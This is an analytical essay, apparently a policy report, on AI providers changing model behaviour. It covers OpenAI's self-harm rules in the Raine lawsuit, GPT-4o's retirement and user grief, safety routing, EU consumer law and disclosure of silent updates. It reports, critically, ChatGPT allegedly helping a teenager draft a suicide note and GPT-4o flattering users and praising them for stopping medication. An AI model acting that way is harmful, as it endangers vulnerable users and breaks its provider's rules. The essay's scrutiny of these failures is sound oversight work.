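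The September exercise would not have been enough for this because its participants ranked answers without seeing the rules or weighing one aim against another. A modest adaptation might have worked. OpenAI could have shown people several replies to a lonely user, ranging from affectionate to brisk, and explained what effects experts expected each to have over six months. It could then have asked which should be the default and whether users should be able to change it.

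### The self-harm rules in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. On October 22, five days before the mental health revision, they amended the suit to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, reports that the amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

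Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers, compares three texts:

- The guidelines of July 2022 listed self-harm among the kinds of content that the assistant should refuse with a line such as "I can't answer that".
- The first Model Spec, of May 8, 2024, told the assistant to let users feel heard, to offer crisis resources, and to "not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI launched GPT-4o five days later.
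- The Spec of February 12, 2025 left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. A separate section on risky situations told the assistant to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

The complaint alleges that OpenAI made both revisions to keep people talking to ChatGPT, at the expense of their safety.

But Ostrovsky notes that both versions of the Spec also said the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The complaint quotes ChatGPT offering to help Adam write a note to his parents about his death. If the conversations went as the complaint describes, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's existing rules, and the revisions did not permit what it did.

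The family's better argument is that the instruction to stay in the conversation made the ban on encouraging self-harm hard to follow. Jay Edelson, one of their lawyers, told Ostrovsky that contradictory rules are bound to cause problems. The two rules do not strictly contradict each other, since a counselor on a crisis line follows both. But in an August 2025 post quoted in the complaint, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. The complaint also cites OpenAI's test results for instructions on self-harm, where GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single questions and 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. If those figures are right, the Spec required the model to stay in the kind of conversation where its safeguards worked worst.

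The complaint is weaker on what the 2022 rule required. It describes a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the guideline it reproduces covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A boy who writes that life feels meaningless is not asking for such content. Even if the rule covered him, "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to a frightened teenager, and the May 2024 text at least included an instruction to mention crisis resources.

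The evidence on timing is mixed too. According to the complaint, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and the share of messages about self-harm rose tenfold. The lawyers connect this with the February revision. But they also allege that ChatGPT was discussing methods of suicide with him in January, before OpenAI published that revision, and The Verge had reported that the revision did not immediately change the product. Later model updates or his worsening condition could also explain the increase. The May 2024 revision is a more plausible cause because it came just before the model he used, but the complaint does not show how much it influenced that model's training.

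OpenAI replied in court on November 25, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as calling the death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still give terrible answers at other times.

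There appear to have been no reports since then of a ruling on these allegations or a date for the jury trial the family requested. Other cases have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026.

The suit also gives providers an incentive to publish vague rules or none at all. The family's lawyers could compare OpenAI's rules on different dates because the company publishes its Spec. A provider that publishes nothing, or writes only that its model should act responsibly, is harder to accuse of weakening a rule. Courts and regulators could reduce this incentive by treating the lack of a published rule as itself a failing.

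### Whether tightening a rule needs less consultation than loosening it

The Raine complaint relies on the common intuition that a company needs a better reason to relax a safety rule than to tighten one. If that is right, perhaps a company can also tighten rules with less consultation. One argument for this is that an overly strict rule mostly causes losses that the company can stop by relaxing it again, while an overly lax one can lead to a death. Another is that permissive products attract users, so a company often has a commercial reason to loosen rules, and its judgment deserves less trust when it loosens them.

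Both arguments depend on a tighter rule doing little harm, but it can deprive people of help, speech or privacy. Suppose 100,000 people a week talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and it gives 10 of them an answer that makes an attempt more likely. A rule ending all such conversations would protect those 10. If the chatbot would have persuaded one in 1,000 of the others to call a crisis line, the same rule would prevent about 100 calls. The figures are invented, and nobody knows how many of those calls would have saved a life. But some of the people who never call may die, and the provider cannot reverse that by relaxing the rule later. It may not even notice, because a call that was never made leaves no record.

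The harms to speech and privacy are usually smaller but affect more people. A strict ban on depicting self-harm stops a novelist from using the system to write a suicidal character. Special rules for teenagers require the system to identify them by analyzing how people write or asking for documents, and an adult mistaken for a 16-year-old can no longer do some things he could do before. Encouraging a girl to involve her parents is usually good advice, but not if her father is hurting her. The December 2025 rules mention other trusted adults, so OpenAI seems to have considered this, but girls in that position could have told it whether the wording was enough.

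Changes also can't always be clearly classed as loosening or tightening the rules. When OpenAI replaced flat refusals with supportive conversation in May 2024, it loosened the limits on what ChatGPT could discuss and tightened its duty to offer help. The family's lawyers say this removed a protection, but a user who had previously received only "I can't answer that" might well have said it added one. If tightening required less consultation, the company would have an obvious reason to describe every change as tightening.

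Whether a provider should consult users before changing a rule depends more on urgency than on whether the change tightens or loosens the rule. Tightening is often urgent because someone may be in immediate danger, while loosening can usually wait a month. But if a drug abuse filter stops a chatbot from explaining how to use naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, the provider should loosen the filter immediately and consult afterwards. And a tightening that is no longer urgent, such as writing a permanent root rule after the model has already changed, deserves as much consultation as a loosening with similar effects.

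OpenAI has only roughly followed the intuition that loosening rules calls for more public consultation than tightening them. It gathered public views before the February 2025 revision, which loosened several rules, and relied on experts for the stricter rules of October and December 2025. The October 2026 revision relaxed the rule on side effects, but OpenAI asked for public comment only after publishing it. Users can now override that rule, but an agent that deletes a shared folder or sends an email in error may also harm colleagues and strangers, who cannot opt back into the protection. OpenAI mentioned no emergency that would have prevented it from asking them first.

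## What users lose in a sudden change, and their rights to notice and exit

Even when a provider is right to change a system overnight, users can lose work, attachment or choice, and these losses call for different remedies. A translator who spent months adapting her prompts to the old model has lost work and needs time to redo it. A man who talked to the same chatbot persona every evening has lost something he was attached to, and extra time might only delay his grief. A subscriber who paid to pick her own model has lost a choice, even if the replacement suits her just as well.

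Much of the evidence comes from August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as part of a product launch, not in response to an incident. The case shows how a sudden change to a familiar system affects people, but not how much of that harm an emergency would excuse.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models the same day. Willison had not expected the change. According to the release notes he quoted, conversations that had used an old model would switch automatically to the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Fortune reported that Altman replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o." Within days, paying subscribers could select GPT-4o again.

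On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and 0.1 percent of, say, 500 million daily users is half a million people.

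OpenAI has given very different amounts of notice for different models:

| Model | Announcement | Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, first removal | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | February 13, 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4o, retirement | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
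| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |

*OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (Thurrott, 2026) gives the date of GPT-5's announcement. Oddly, OpenAI gave o3 users six times as much notice as GPT-4o users, who had already protested once. OpenAI could reply that GPT-4o users had known since August that the model would not last.

Organizations got more time than individuals. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. The seven extra weeks helped those customers if they had built work on the model, while a freelance translator with an ordinary subscription had 15 days.

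### Who posted under #keep4o, and why

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13 percent mentioned dependence on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, 27 percent expressed attachment to it, and 6 percent did both. One user called the sudden loss of a creative partner a huge blow to business. Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

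Attachment came up twice as often as work, but this is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. Someone who misses a companion has more reason to join a public campaign than a programmer whose script stops working, who will probably spend the afternoon fixing it.

Lai also used a keyword search to look for signs that losing a choice turned private complaints into a protest about rights. Among the 72 posts that explicitly described a loss of choice, 31 percent also made claims about rights or consent, compared with 15 percent of the rest. But the whole difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which made such claims. The other 41 posts described the loss more mildly and made such claims no more often than posts that barely mentioned choice. Lai calls the removal of choice a key catalyst but acknowledges that the design can only show an association.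 People who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced".

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same movement until the end of March 2026, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a language model, classified the posts. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style and the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and only 11 percent personalized help or a history of working together.

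Of the 27,560 posts that demanded something, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42 percent wanted access to GPT-4o. About 12 percent wanted a fairer transition, with proper notice or an adequate replacement, and 1 percent wanted compensation or some other specific redress. OpenAI could therefore have met the most common demand without keeping GPT-4o running. These figures are rough. One person and five models recoded 200 posts to check the coding of the reasons and agreed moderately well, but Wu had not yet run such a check on the demands.

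Neither study can show how common these feelings were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each on average. People who welcomed GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to use the hashtag, and some of those who suffered most may have said nothing in public. People may also exaggerate when they write for an audience. When a user writes that GPT-4o saved him from depression, the post cannot show whether he would have done better or worse without it. OpenAI could learn much more by asking a random sample of users the same questions before and after a change.

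### Grief after an update

Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues that also covers an earlier case. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The removal was much closer to a fast fix than GPT-4o's retirement was. It also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection.

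The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum, and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

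Comparing the same forum before and after an update is better than looking only at a protest hashtag, because the forum also contains ordinary posts. But an unpopular update draws angry people to a forum, so part of the rise may come from new posters rather than regulars whose mood changed. De Freitas points out that the words in a post are not a diagnosis, and that Reddit users are not typical of the population. He expects average users would react too, but less strongly.

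De Freitas worries that attachment to a chatbot exposes people to emotional harm from a company's decisions, though he does not regard attachment as a problem in itself, since it can give people real support. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, found that how people make sense of an ending depends partly on whether it seems final and on how human the companion seemed. They write that no platform has deliberately designed how such relationships end.

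Users have improvised instead. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes people who give a new model behavioral instructions to preserve a companion. A provider could make that easier by letting users transfer a persona's instructions and memories to the new model. This would not help anyone who believes, like Rui's owner, that the companion was the model itself, though such a person might still want warning of the end. One user in Lai's study regretted having had no chance to say goodbye. An emergency fix may rule out warning, but the provider can at least keep the old conversations readable.

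### Whether newer models were less empathetic

Many protesters complained that OpenAI's newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations in which the user was, for example, grieving, lonely or suicidal. Each script was run five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

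| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in recognizing a crisis and avoiding unsafe advice were not. The gap in recognizing a crisis mattered most in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, where GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 in its second and third replies and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did worse at avoiding unsafe advice in a conversation about panic attacks, scoring 7.64 to GPT-4o's 9.68.

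The test has serious limits. The automated judge is a product of the first author's company, and nobody compared its scores with human clinicians' scores. The test used GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, rather than the full GPT-5 that became ChatGPT's default. The GPT-4o in the test may also have differed from the one that users missed. Wu notes that OpenAI never gave developers a permanent copy of the later ChatGPT version, and that on February 17, 2026, it withdrew the one that tracked ChatGPT.

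Even if the result is accurate, it does not show that users imagined the change. The judge scored whether a reply recognized and validated the user's feelings, which is different from humor, familiarity or a particular way of talking. A new model could match the old one on that score and still be no substitute for it. OpenAI acknowledged that subscribers preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. But the scores do suggest that some of them were choosing a model that was worse at noticing when they were in danger, probably without knowing it.

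### Sending distressed users to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI began overriding subscribers' choice of model in some conversations. Adam Raine's parents had sued the company on August 26. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI had found that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed safety guidelines more consistently.

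Users noticed the switching in late September, and many were furious, as Belanger (2025) describes in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing the system. He wrote that ChatGPT decided message by message whether to switch, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

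The case for the routing is strong when someone may be about to attempt suicide. The harm is grave, and the lawsuit had given OpenAI specific reason to fear it. People who picked GPT-4o for its tone had not agreed to worse help in a crisis, and someone in that state is in a poor position to compare models. On the other hand, subscribers had paid for a choice of model, and a detector will often be wrong about who is in danger.

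Suppose a million people each send one message, and 1,000 of them are in acute distress. A detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else will reroute 900 people in danger and 19,980 who are not. More than 95 percent of the people who lose their chosen model were therefore flagged wrongly. This may still be a good trade, because one answer in an unfamiliar tone is a tiny loss compared with a suicide attempt. But a widower who talks about his late wife every evening may set off the detector every time, and in practice lose the model he pays for.

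How much users lose from the routing therefore depends on which conversations OpenAI reroutes. On September 2 the company gave acute distress as its example, whereas Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics", which could include most of what a lonely person wants to discuss. Acute distress justified acting before asking users, but sadness in general did not. More than 90 physicians helped OpenAI with its research on how models should behave in mental health contexts. In the more than three weeks between the announcement and Turley's explanation, the company could also have asked subscribers which conversations they would accept having rerouted.

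It also matters whether the second model helps. Keeman and Keeman's scores suggest that it helps with recognizing a crisis, but each conversation they tested used only one model. A sudden change of voice might itself upset someone who has just disclosed something painful, and their test could not detect that. An on-screen label showing which model is answering would be better than expecting a person in crisis to ask.

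On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and reported that it now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did. ChatGPT then began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had picked a model that does not reason before answering, such as GPT-4o. Answers came faster, but users still could not keep the model they had picked. OpenAI had set no end date for the routing and named no repair that would make it unnecessary, so it was a new rule rather than a temporary measure. In Wu's study, about a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed interventions of this kind, a category that also included changes to safety mechanisms and restrictions on behavior.

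### When past behavior creates a legitimate expectation

People who object to a sudden change often assume that they were entitled to the old behavior. English courts have a doctrine of legitimate expectations for such claims, but it applies to public bodies, not companies. In the GCHQ case of 1984, the government had banned staff at its signals intelligence agency from belonging to national trade unions. The House of Lords held that the government's long practice of consulting staff would normally have entitled them to be consulted before the ban, but that national security outweighed this. In the Coughlan case of 1999, a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman that she could stay in a particular home for as long as she chose. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because no overriding public interest justified closing the home.

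The staff at GCHQ claimed a right to be heard, while Pamela Coughlan claimed a right to stay in her home. Most chatbot users have a stronger claim to a warning than to the old behavior. OpenAI updated GPT-4o often, so users could not reasonably expect its answers to stay exactly the same. But by Wu's count it had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, and users could reasonably expect that it would not be removed on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's promise in January 2026 to "always be clear about what's changing and when" strengthens the claim to notice for later changes.

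Users' claims also depend on what the company encouraged. Lai argues that platforms that deliberately cultivate companion-like personas take on obligations for how users' relationships with those personas end. Replika was built around intimacy, so adults who subscribed for that reason had a stronger claim than people who became attached to ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets as a general assistant. That claim gave Replika a reason to look for a narrower fix, such as checking users' ages, before removing the function for adults worldwide, though it could not have justified exposing children to sexual content.

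In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls ties legitimate expectations to the public rules of a just scheme. In his view, people are entitled to what those rules promise them, not to whatever they have grown used to. When ChatGPT praised users for stopping their medication in April 2025, it violated OpenAI's published rules, so nobody was entitled to more such praise. A published rule would not always be enough, either. Even if xAI had openly promised that Grok would undress strangers in photos, its subscribers would have had no legitimate expectation of it, because xAI could not give away the rights of the people in the photos.

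Behavior that mainly endangers the user who wants it is harder to judge. An adult may knowingly prefer an AI companion that keeps her talking until three in the morning. She can fairly ask the provider to respect that decision, but not to keep supplying something it has good reason to think is hurting her. A provider that has fostered dependence has reason to phase the behavior out, unless the immediate danger of continuing it is worse than the shock of losing it. Similarly, a doctor who realizes that a sedative is harming a patient will often lower the dose gradually, because stopping all at once can be dangerous.

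### The European Union's rule on changing a digital service

For companies, consumer law settles some of this. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital services that a consumer uses over a period of time. Its conditions do not apply to changes that are necessary to keep a service in conformity, meaning in line with the contract and with what consumers can reasonably expect from a service of that kind. If a change goes further, the provider has to meet several conditions:

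- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The provider informs the consumer clearly.
- If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's access or use, the provider also gives reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The notice has to describe the change and mention the right to leave or to keep the old version.

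A consumer who suffers more than minor harm from the change can cancel free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. This right does not apply if the provider lets the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service remains in conformity. OpenAI did something similar for subscribers when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025, but free users would have had to start paying.

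Farinha (2021), in *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader*, reads "modification" broadly, as any technical change to a service's features, even one that affects a single account. On that reading, editing a system prompt is a modification, and so is routing, at least for the people whose messages ChatGPT reroutes. Farinha also thinks the requirement of a valid reason should stop companies from giving themselves unlimited freedom to change a service.

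The Directive also covers many services that consumers receive in exchange for personal data instead of money. A right to cancel adds very little for someone on a free plan, who could always close his account. The Directive protects only consumers, so it excludes the translator who uses a chatbot purely for her business. Member states may decide whether to cover people who use a service for both work and private life. Lost work is the easiest loss to value in money, but people who lose it in business have the weakest protection under the Directive.

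### Applying Article 19 to a rollback and a new rule

OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 would probably have qualified for the exemption. A general-purpose assistant that encourages people to abandon medical treatment falls short of what consumers can reasonably expect, and removing the faulty update brought it closer to that standard. The Directive may even require such a fix because, according to Farinha, consumers can demand that a provider correct a service that is not in conformity within a reasonable time, free of charge and without significant inconvenience.

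The exemption covers a rollback only if it removes a fault. A company that restored an old model because it was cheaper to run would have to meet the conditions. A rollback can also remove a useful new feature that came in the same update as the fault, and users who had come to rely on that feature could argue that withdrawing it was not necessary for conformity.

A new rule is more likely to go beyond what conformity requires. For example, the chatbot that recommends double doses of a heart drug has to stop giving those answers, but if refusing questions about that one drug would be enough, refusing to discuss any doses goes further and Article 19 applies. The carers who lose correct answers would then need to show that the harm to them is more than minor. This may be difficult, because Farinha quotes a passage from the Directive's preamble under which the harm has to be assessed objectively,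 in view of the nature and purpose of the service. A court might conclude that a general chatbot that no longer discusses doses is still much the same product, even if one family badly needed those answers.

Article 19 contains no separate exception for emergencies. If the broad refusal does more than minor harm, the provider owes notice "reasonably in advance", which it cannot give for an instruction it adds at midnight. A court might accept very short notice as reasonable when lives are at risk, or treat the broad refusal as necessary for the first few days. A provider would take less legal risk by adopting the narrow refusal at once and giving notice before extending it.

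A right to cancel lets users leave a service, but it does not entitle them to get the old behavior back. A subscriber who missed Grok's ability to undress people could perhaps have ended his contract after xAI limited it in January 2026, but he could not have forced xAI to restore it. Canceling would not have brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT either. Some users instead set up their own versions of the model through the API, where it was still available, Fortune reported in February 2026.

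### Contracts that promise no stable model

Companies that build on a provider's model generally have to rely on their contracts. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. Over 13 months and 248,400 calls, models from five providers assessed startups for a simulated investment fund. The startups' founders differed only in name and university, and every model favored founders from elite universities. Of the four models in the first round, two had been retired within about a year, a third was no longer available through the service Facchini used, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, had changed under the same name. Its preference for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

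Facchini also read the terms and documentation of the five providers and one hosting company, coding 43 passages with help from a language model. None of the companies promised in their contracts to keep a particular model stable or to announce changes to it, and all of them reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. This finding rests on one person's reading of public documents, not on the 248,400 calls, and large customers may have negotiated better terms.

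Providers state notice periods for retiring models in documentation that they can edit at any time. OpenAI and Mistral both state six months for their standard models, but in the one case Facchini could check for each, they gave three. Anthropic states 60 days, and Google states no minimum for its stable models. On October 8, 2026, Google began redirecting requests for one version of Gemini to the next and recorded this in its changelog.

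These periods would give little protection against a fast fix even if providers kept to them, because such a fix usually changes a model's behavior but not its name. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from June 12 to July 1, 2026, and the company then redeployed Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. A customer whose product depended on answers that the filter now blocks could have to rebuild that product, even though the model kept its name. The contracts that Facchini read would let that customer leave but would not entitle it to the earlier behavior.

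A company that needs a model to stay the same can run one with downloadable weights on its own machines, where no provider can change it. The company then has to find and fix dangerous faults itself, including those discovered outside working hours.

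## What providers should disclose about a fix, and when

Even customers who can't stop a provider from changing a model can reasonably expect to be told when it changes. Urgency may excuse a provider from consulting users before a fix, but it is a poor excuse for not telling them, because a three-sentence notice takes a few minutes to write and needn't delay the fix.

### Why even a good fix needs a notice

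Suppose the provider in the heart drug case makes the narrowest fix that works, and its chatbot now refuses only questions about that drug. A carer who gets an unexplained refusal doesn't know whether she phrased her question badly, the problem is temporary, or the company has made a decision. She may try six rewordings or turn to a less careful chatbot instead of calling a pharmacist. She also can't object to a decision she doesn't know about, or cancel her subscription because of it, so the company can't treat her continued use as acceptance.

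Developers lose time hunting for faults in their own work. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* describes weeks of complaints in early 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On April 23, Anthropic confirmed that the complaints were justified and that three changes had combined to cause the problem. One of them, made on March 4, lowered the default for how hard the model thinks. Anthropic had already reversed that change on April 7.

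Changes also make published safety test results out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the company's new models with the latest versions of its older ones, and warns that the older models' scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. Some of the difference comes from noise or changes in the tests, but OpenAI also says it keeps iterating on its models. Someone who looks up an older model's original card may therefore be reading about a version that is no longer in use.

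Some test scores depend on instructions that a provider can change quickly. OpenAI tests whether its models can finish a task without overwriting a user's data. It tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, so editing those instructions could have made the published score wrong. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, but a system message still sets the model's policy on when to ask for confirmation before a risky action. OpenAI lists the ability to update that policy rapidly as a benefit. It is one, but the published results describe only the policy used during the test.

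### What a notice should contain

An invented notice for the broader version of the heart drug fix might read:

> At 11:40 p.m. GMT on Sunday, we told the chatbot to refuse all questions about medicine doses because it had advised several people to take double the correct dose of a heart drug. The change affects everyone who uses the app or the website, but not the API. If you asked about a dose since Thursday, we recommend checking the answer with a pharmacist. The chatbot will now refuse many questions that it used to answer correctly, possibly including some about vitamins and pet medicines. We will lift or replace this temporary rule within 14 days and post the outcome here. If the rule stops you from getting help you need, you can tell us using the form below. Our staff will read the replies before we decide on anything permanent.

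Providers should disclose what changed, when, for whom and why, the known side effects, whether the change is temporary, and how to object. This notice would take perhaps ten minutes to write.

Providers should say who a fix affects, because the model's name often doesn't make that clear. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed how GPT-5.6 Sol writes its answers in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the model stayed the same in ChatGPT Work and Codex, two OpenAI products for longer tasks and programming. A notice that "GPT-5.6 Sol" had changed would have been wrong for people who used it only in Codex.

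Users need to know the reason for a fix to judge it and to notice when it is no longer needed. If a company says only that it is "improving safety", nobody can tell when that goal has been met.

The advice to check earlier answers is for people whom the fix comes too late to help, such as those Georgetown Law asked about after the GPT-4o rollback. If the answers were about a drug, the provider can often search its logs for those conversations and put a warning in each one. That warning is more urgent than the public notice and should go out as soon as staff can identify the conversations, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

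Side effects are the hardest part of a disclosure to write, because the provider may not know what they are. In August 2024, OpenAI jokingly summarized an update to GPT-4o as "Bug fixes and performance improvements". It added that it would like to tell users exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was an open research problem.

The release note for the faulty update of April 25, 2025 had the same problem. It described subtle changes that made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". OpenAI later conceded that its notes had contained too little information. A longer note still couldn't have warned users about flattery that the company's tests had not measured. But it could have given skeptical readers useful information by mentioning that OpenAI had begun training on thumbs-up ratings and that some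 testers thought the model felt slightly off.

Providers now have better ways to find side effects. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labeled the results automatically. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers and disallowed mental health answers would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. OpenAI also checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the estimates with that model's real record. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

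A provider could test a fix by replaying conversations in this way. For example, replaying last week's questions with the new instruction about doses would show how many questions about vitamins it blocks. The test doesn't have to delay the fix, because the provider can add the instruction on Sunday night, run the replay on Monday, and add the result to the notice on Tuesday.

### How little outsiders can check

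A notice is less useful if nobody outside the company can check it. In their August 2026 study of silent updates, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, which run models made by others. The scorecard has 29 questions for the model makers, on subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, and four more for the hosts. Most questions are worth one point, but those with numerical answers are worth up to three.

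The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI scored the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere scored 22, but two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so it earned a slightly higher share of its available points than OpenAI did.

| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Providers that do it |
| --- | --- |
| Put a version or date in API model names | 9 of 9 |
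| Maintain a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Allow outside benchmarking in their terms | 3 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Publish a changelog that software can read | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact version behind their chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Let outsiders match the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

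Providers publish a lot of safety information but don't link it to the system people use. OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers a version dated August 7, 2025, but the card doesn't specify whether that is the one OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version that developers can call, but outsiders still have to take its word that the same weights, system prompt and classifiers are running.

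One person scored the providers. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so we don't know how closely two raters would have agreed. A low score means only that a practice isn't visible from outside. For example, parts of Meta's API were behind a waiting list during the study.

The totals are less reliable than the zeros because they depend on how many points each item is worth. A provider can earn up to three points for giving long notice before it retires a model but only one for disclosing changes to its safety filters, and someone else might reasonably reverse those weights. For each zero, Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and software references for counterexamples, and one would have been enough to overturn it.

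Some hosts already follow some of the missing practices. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if they do. An auditor who records the hash can confirm a year later that the same files are running. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers. Neither practice would be enough for a chatbot like ChatGPT. The hash would also have to cover the system prompt, the classifiers and the routing, and someone would have to confirm that the company had computed it honestly.

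Outsiders can also check a notice by testing the model, but the terms of six of the nine providers may discourage this. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid using their services to build competing products, and a company could interpret that ban broadly enough to cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing. Without it, an academic who tests for a suspected silent update risks losing her account.

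### Three triggers and one edited prompt

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing these words with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger applies if a change shifts benchmark results beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety prompts, or adds a dangerous ability. The provider then has to repeat the full safety evaluation.
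- A drift trigger applies if answers to a large fixed set of prompts move too far from what they were. The provider then has to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies if the provider alters the system prompt, a classifier, the routing, the available tools, the amount of computing the model may use per answer, or a similar part. The provider then has to log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

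On April 27, 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to curb its flattery. The edit would have set off the component trigger, which applies to any prompt change regardless of its effect. It would probably not have set off the capability trigger, because telling a model to stop flattering people is unlikely to change its math scores much or make it refuse more requests, and it adds no dangerous ability.

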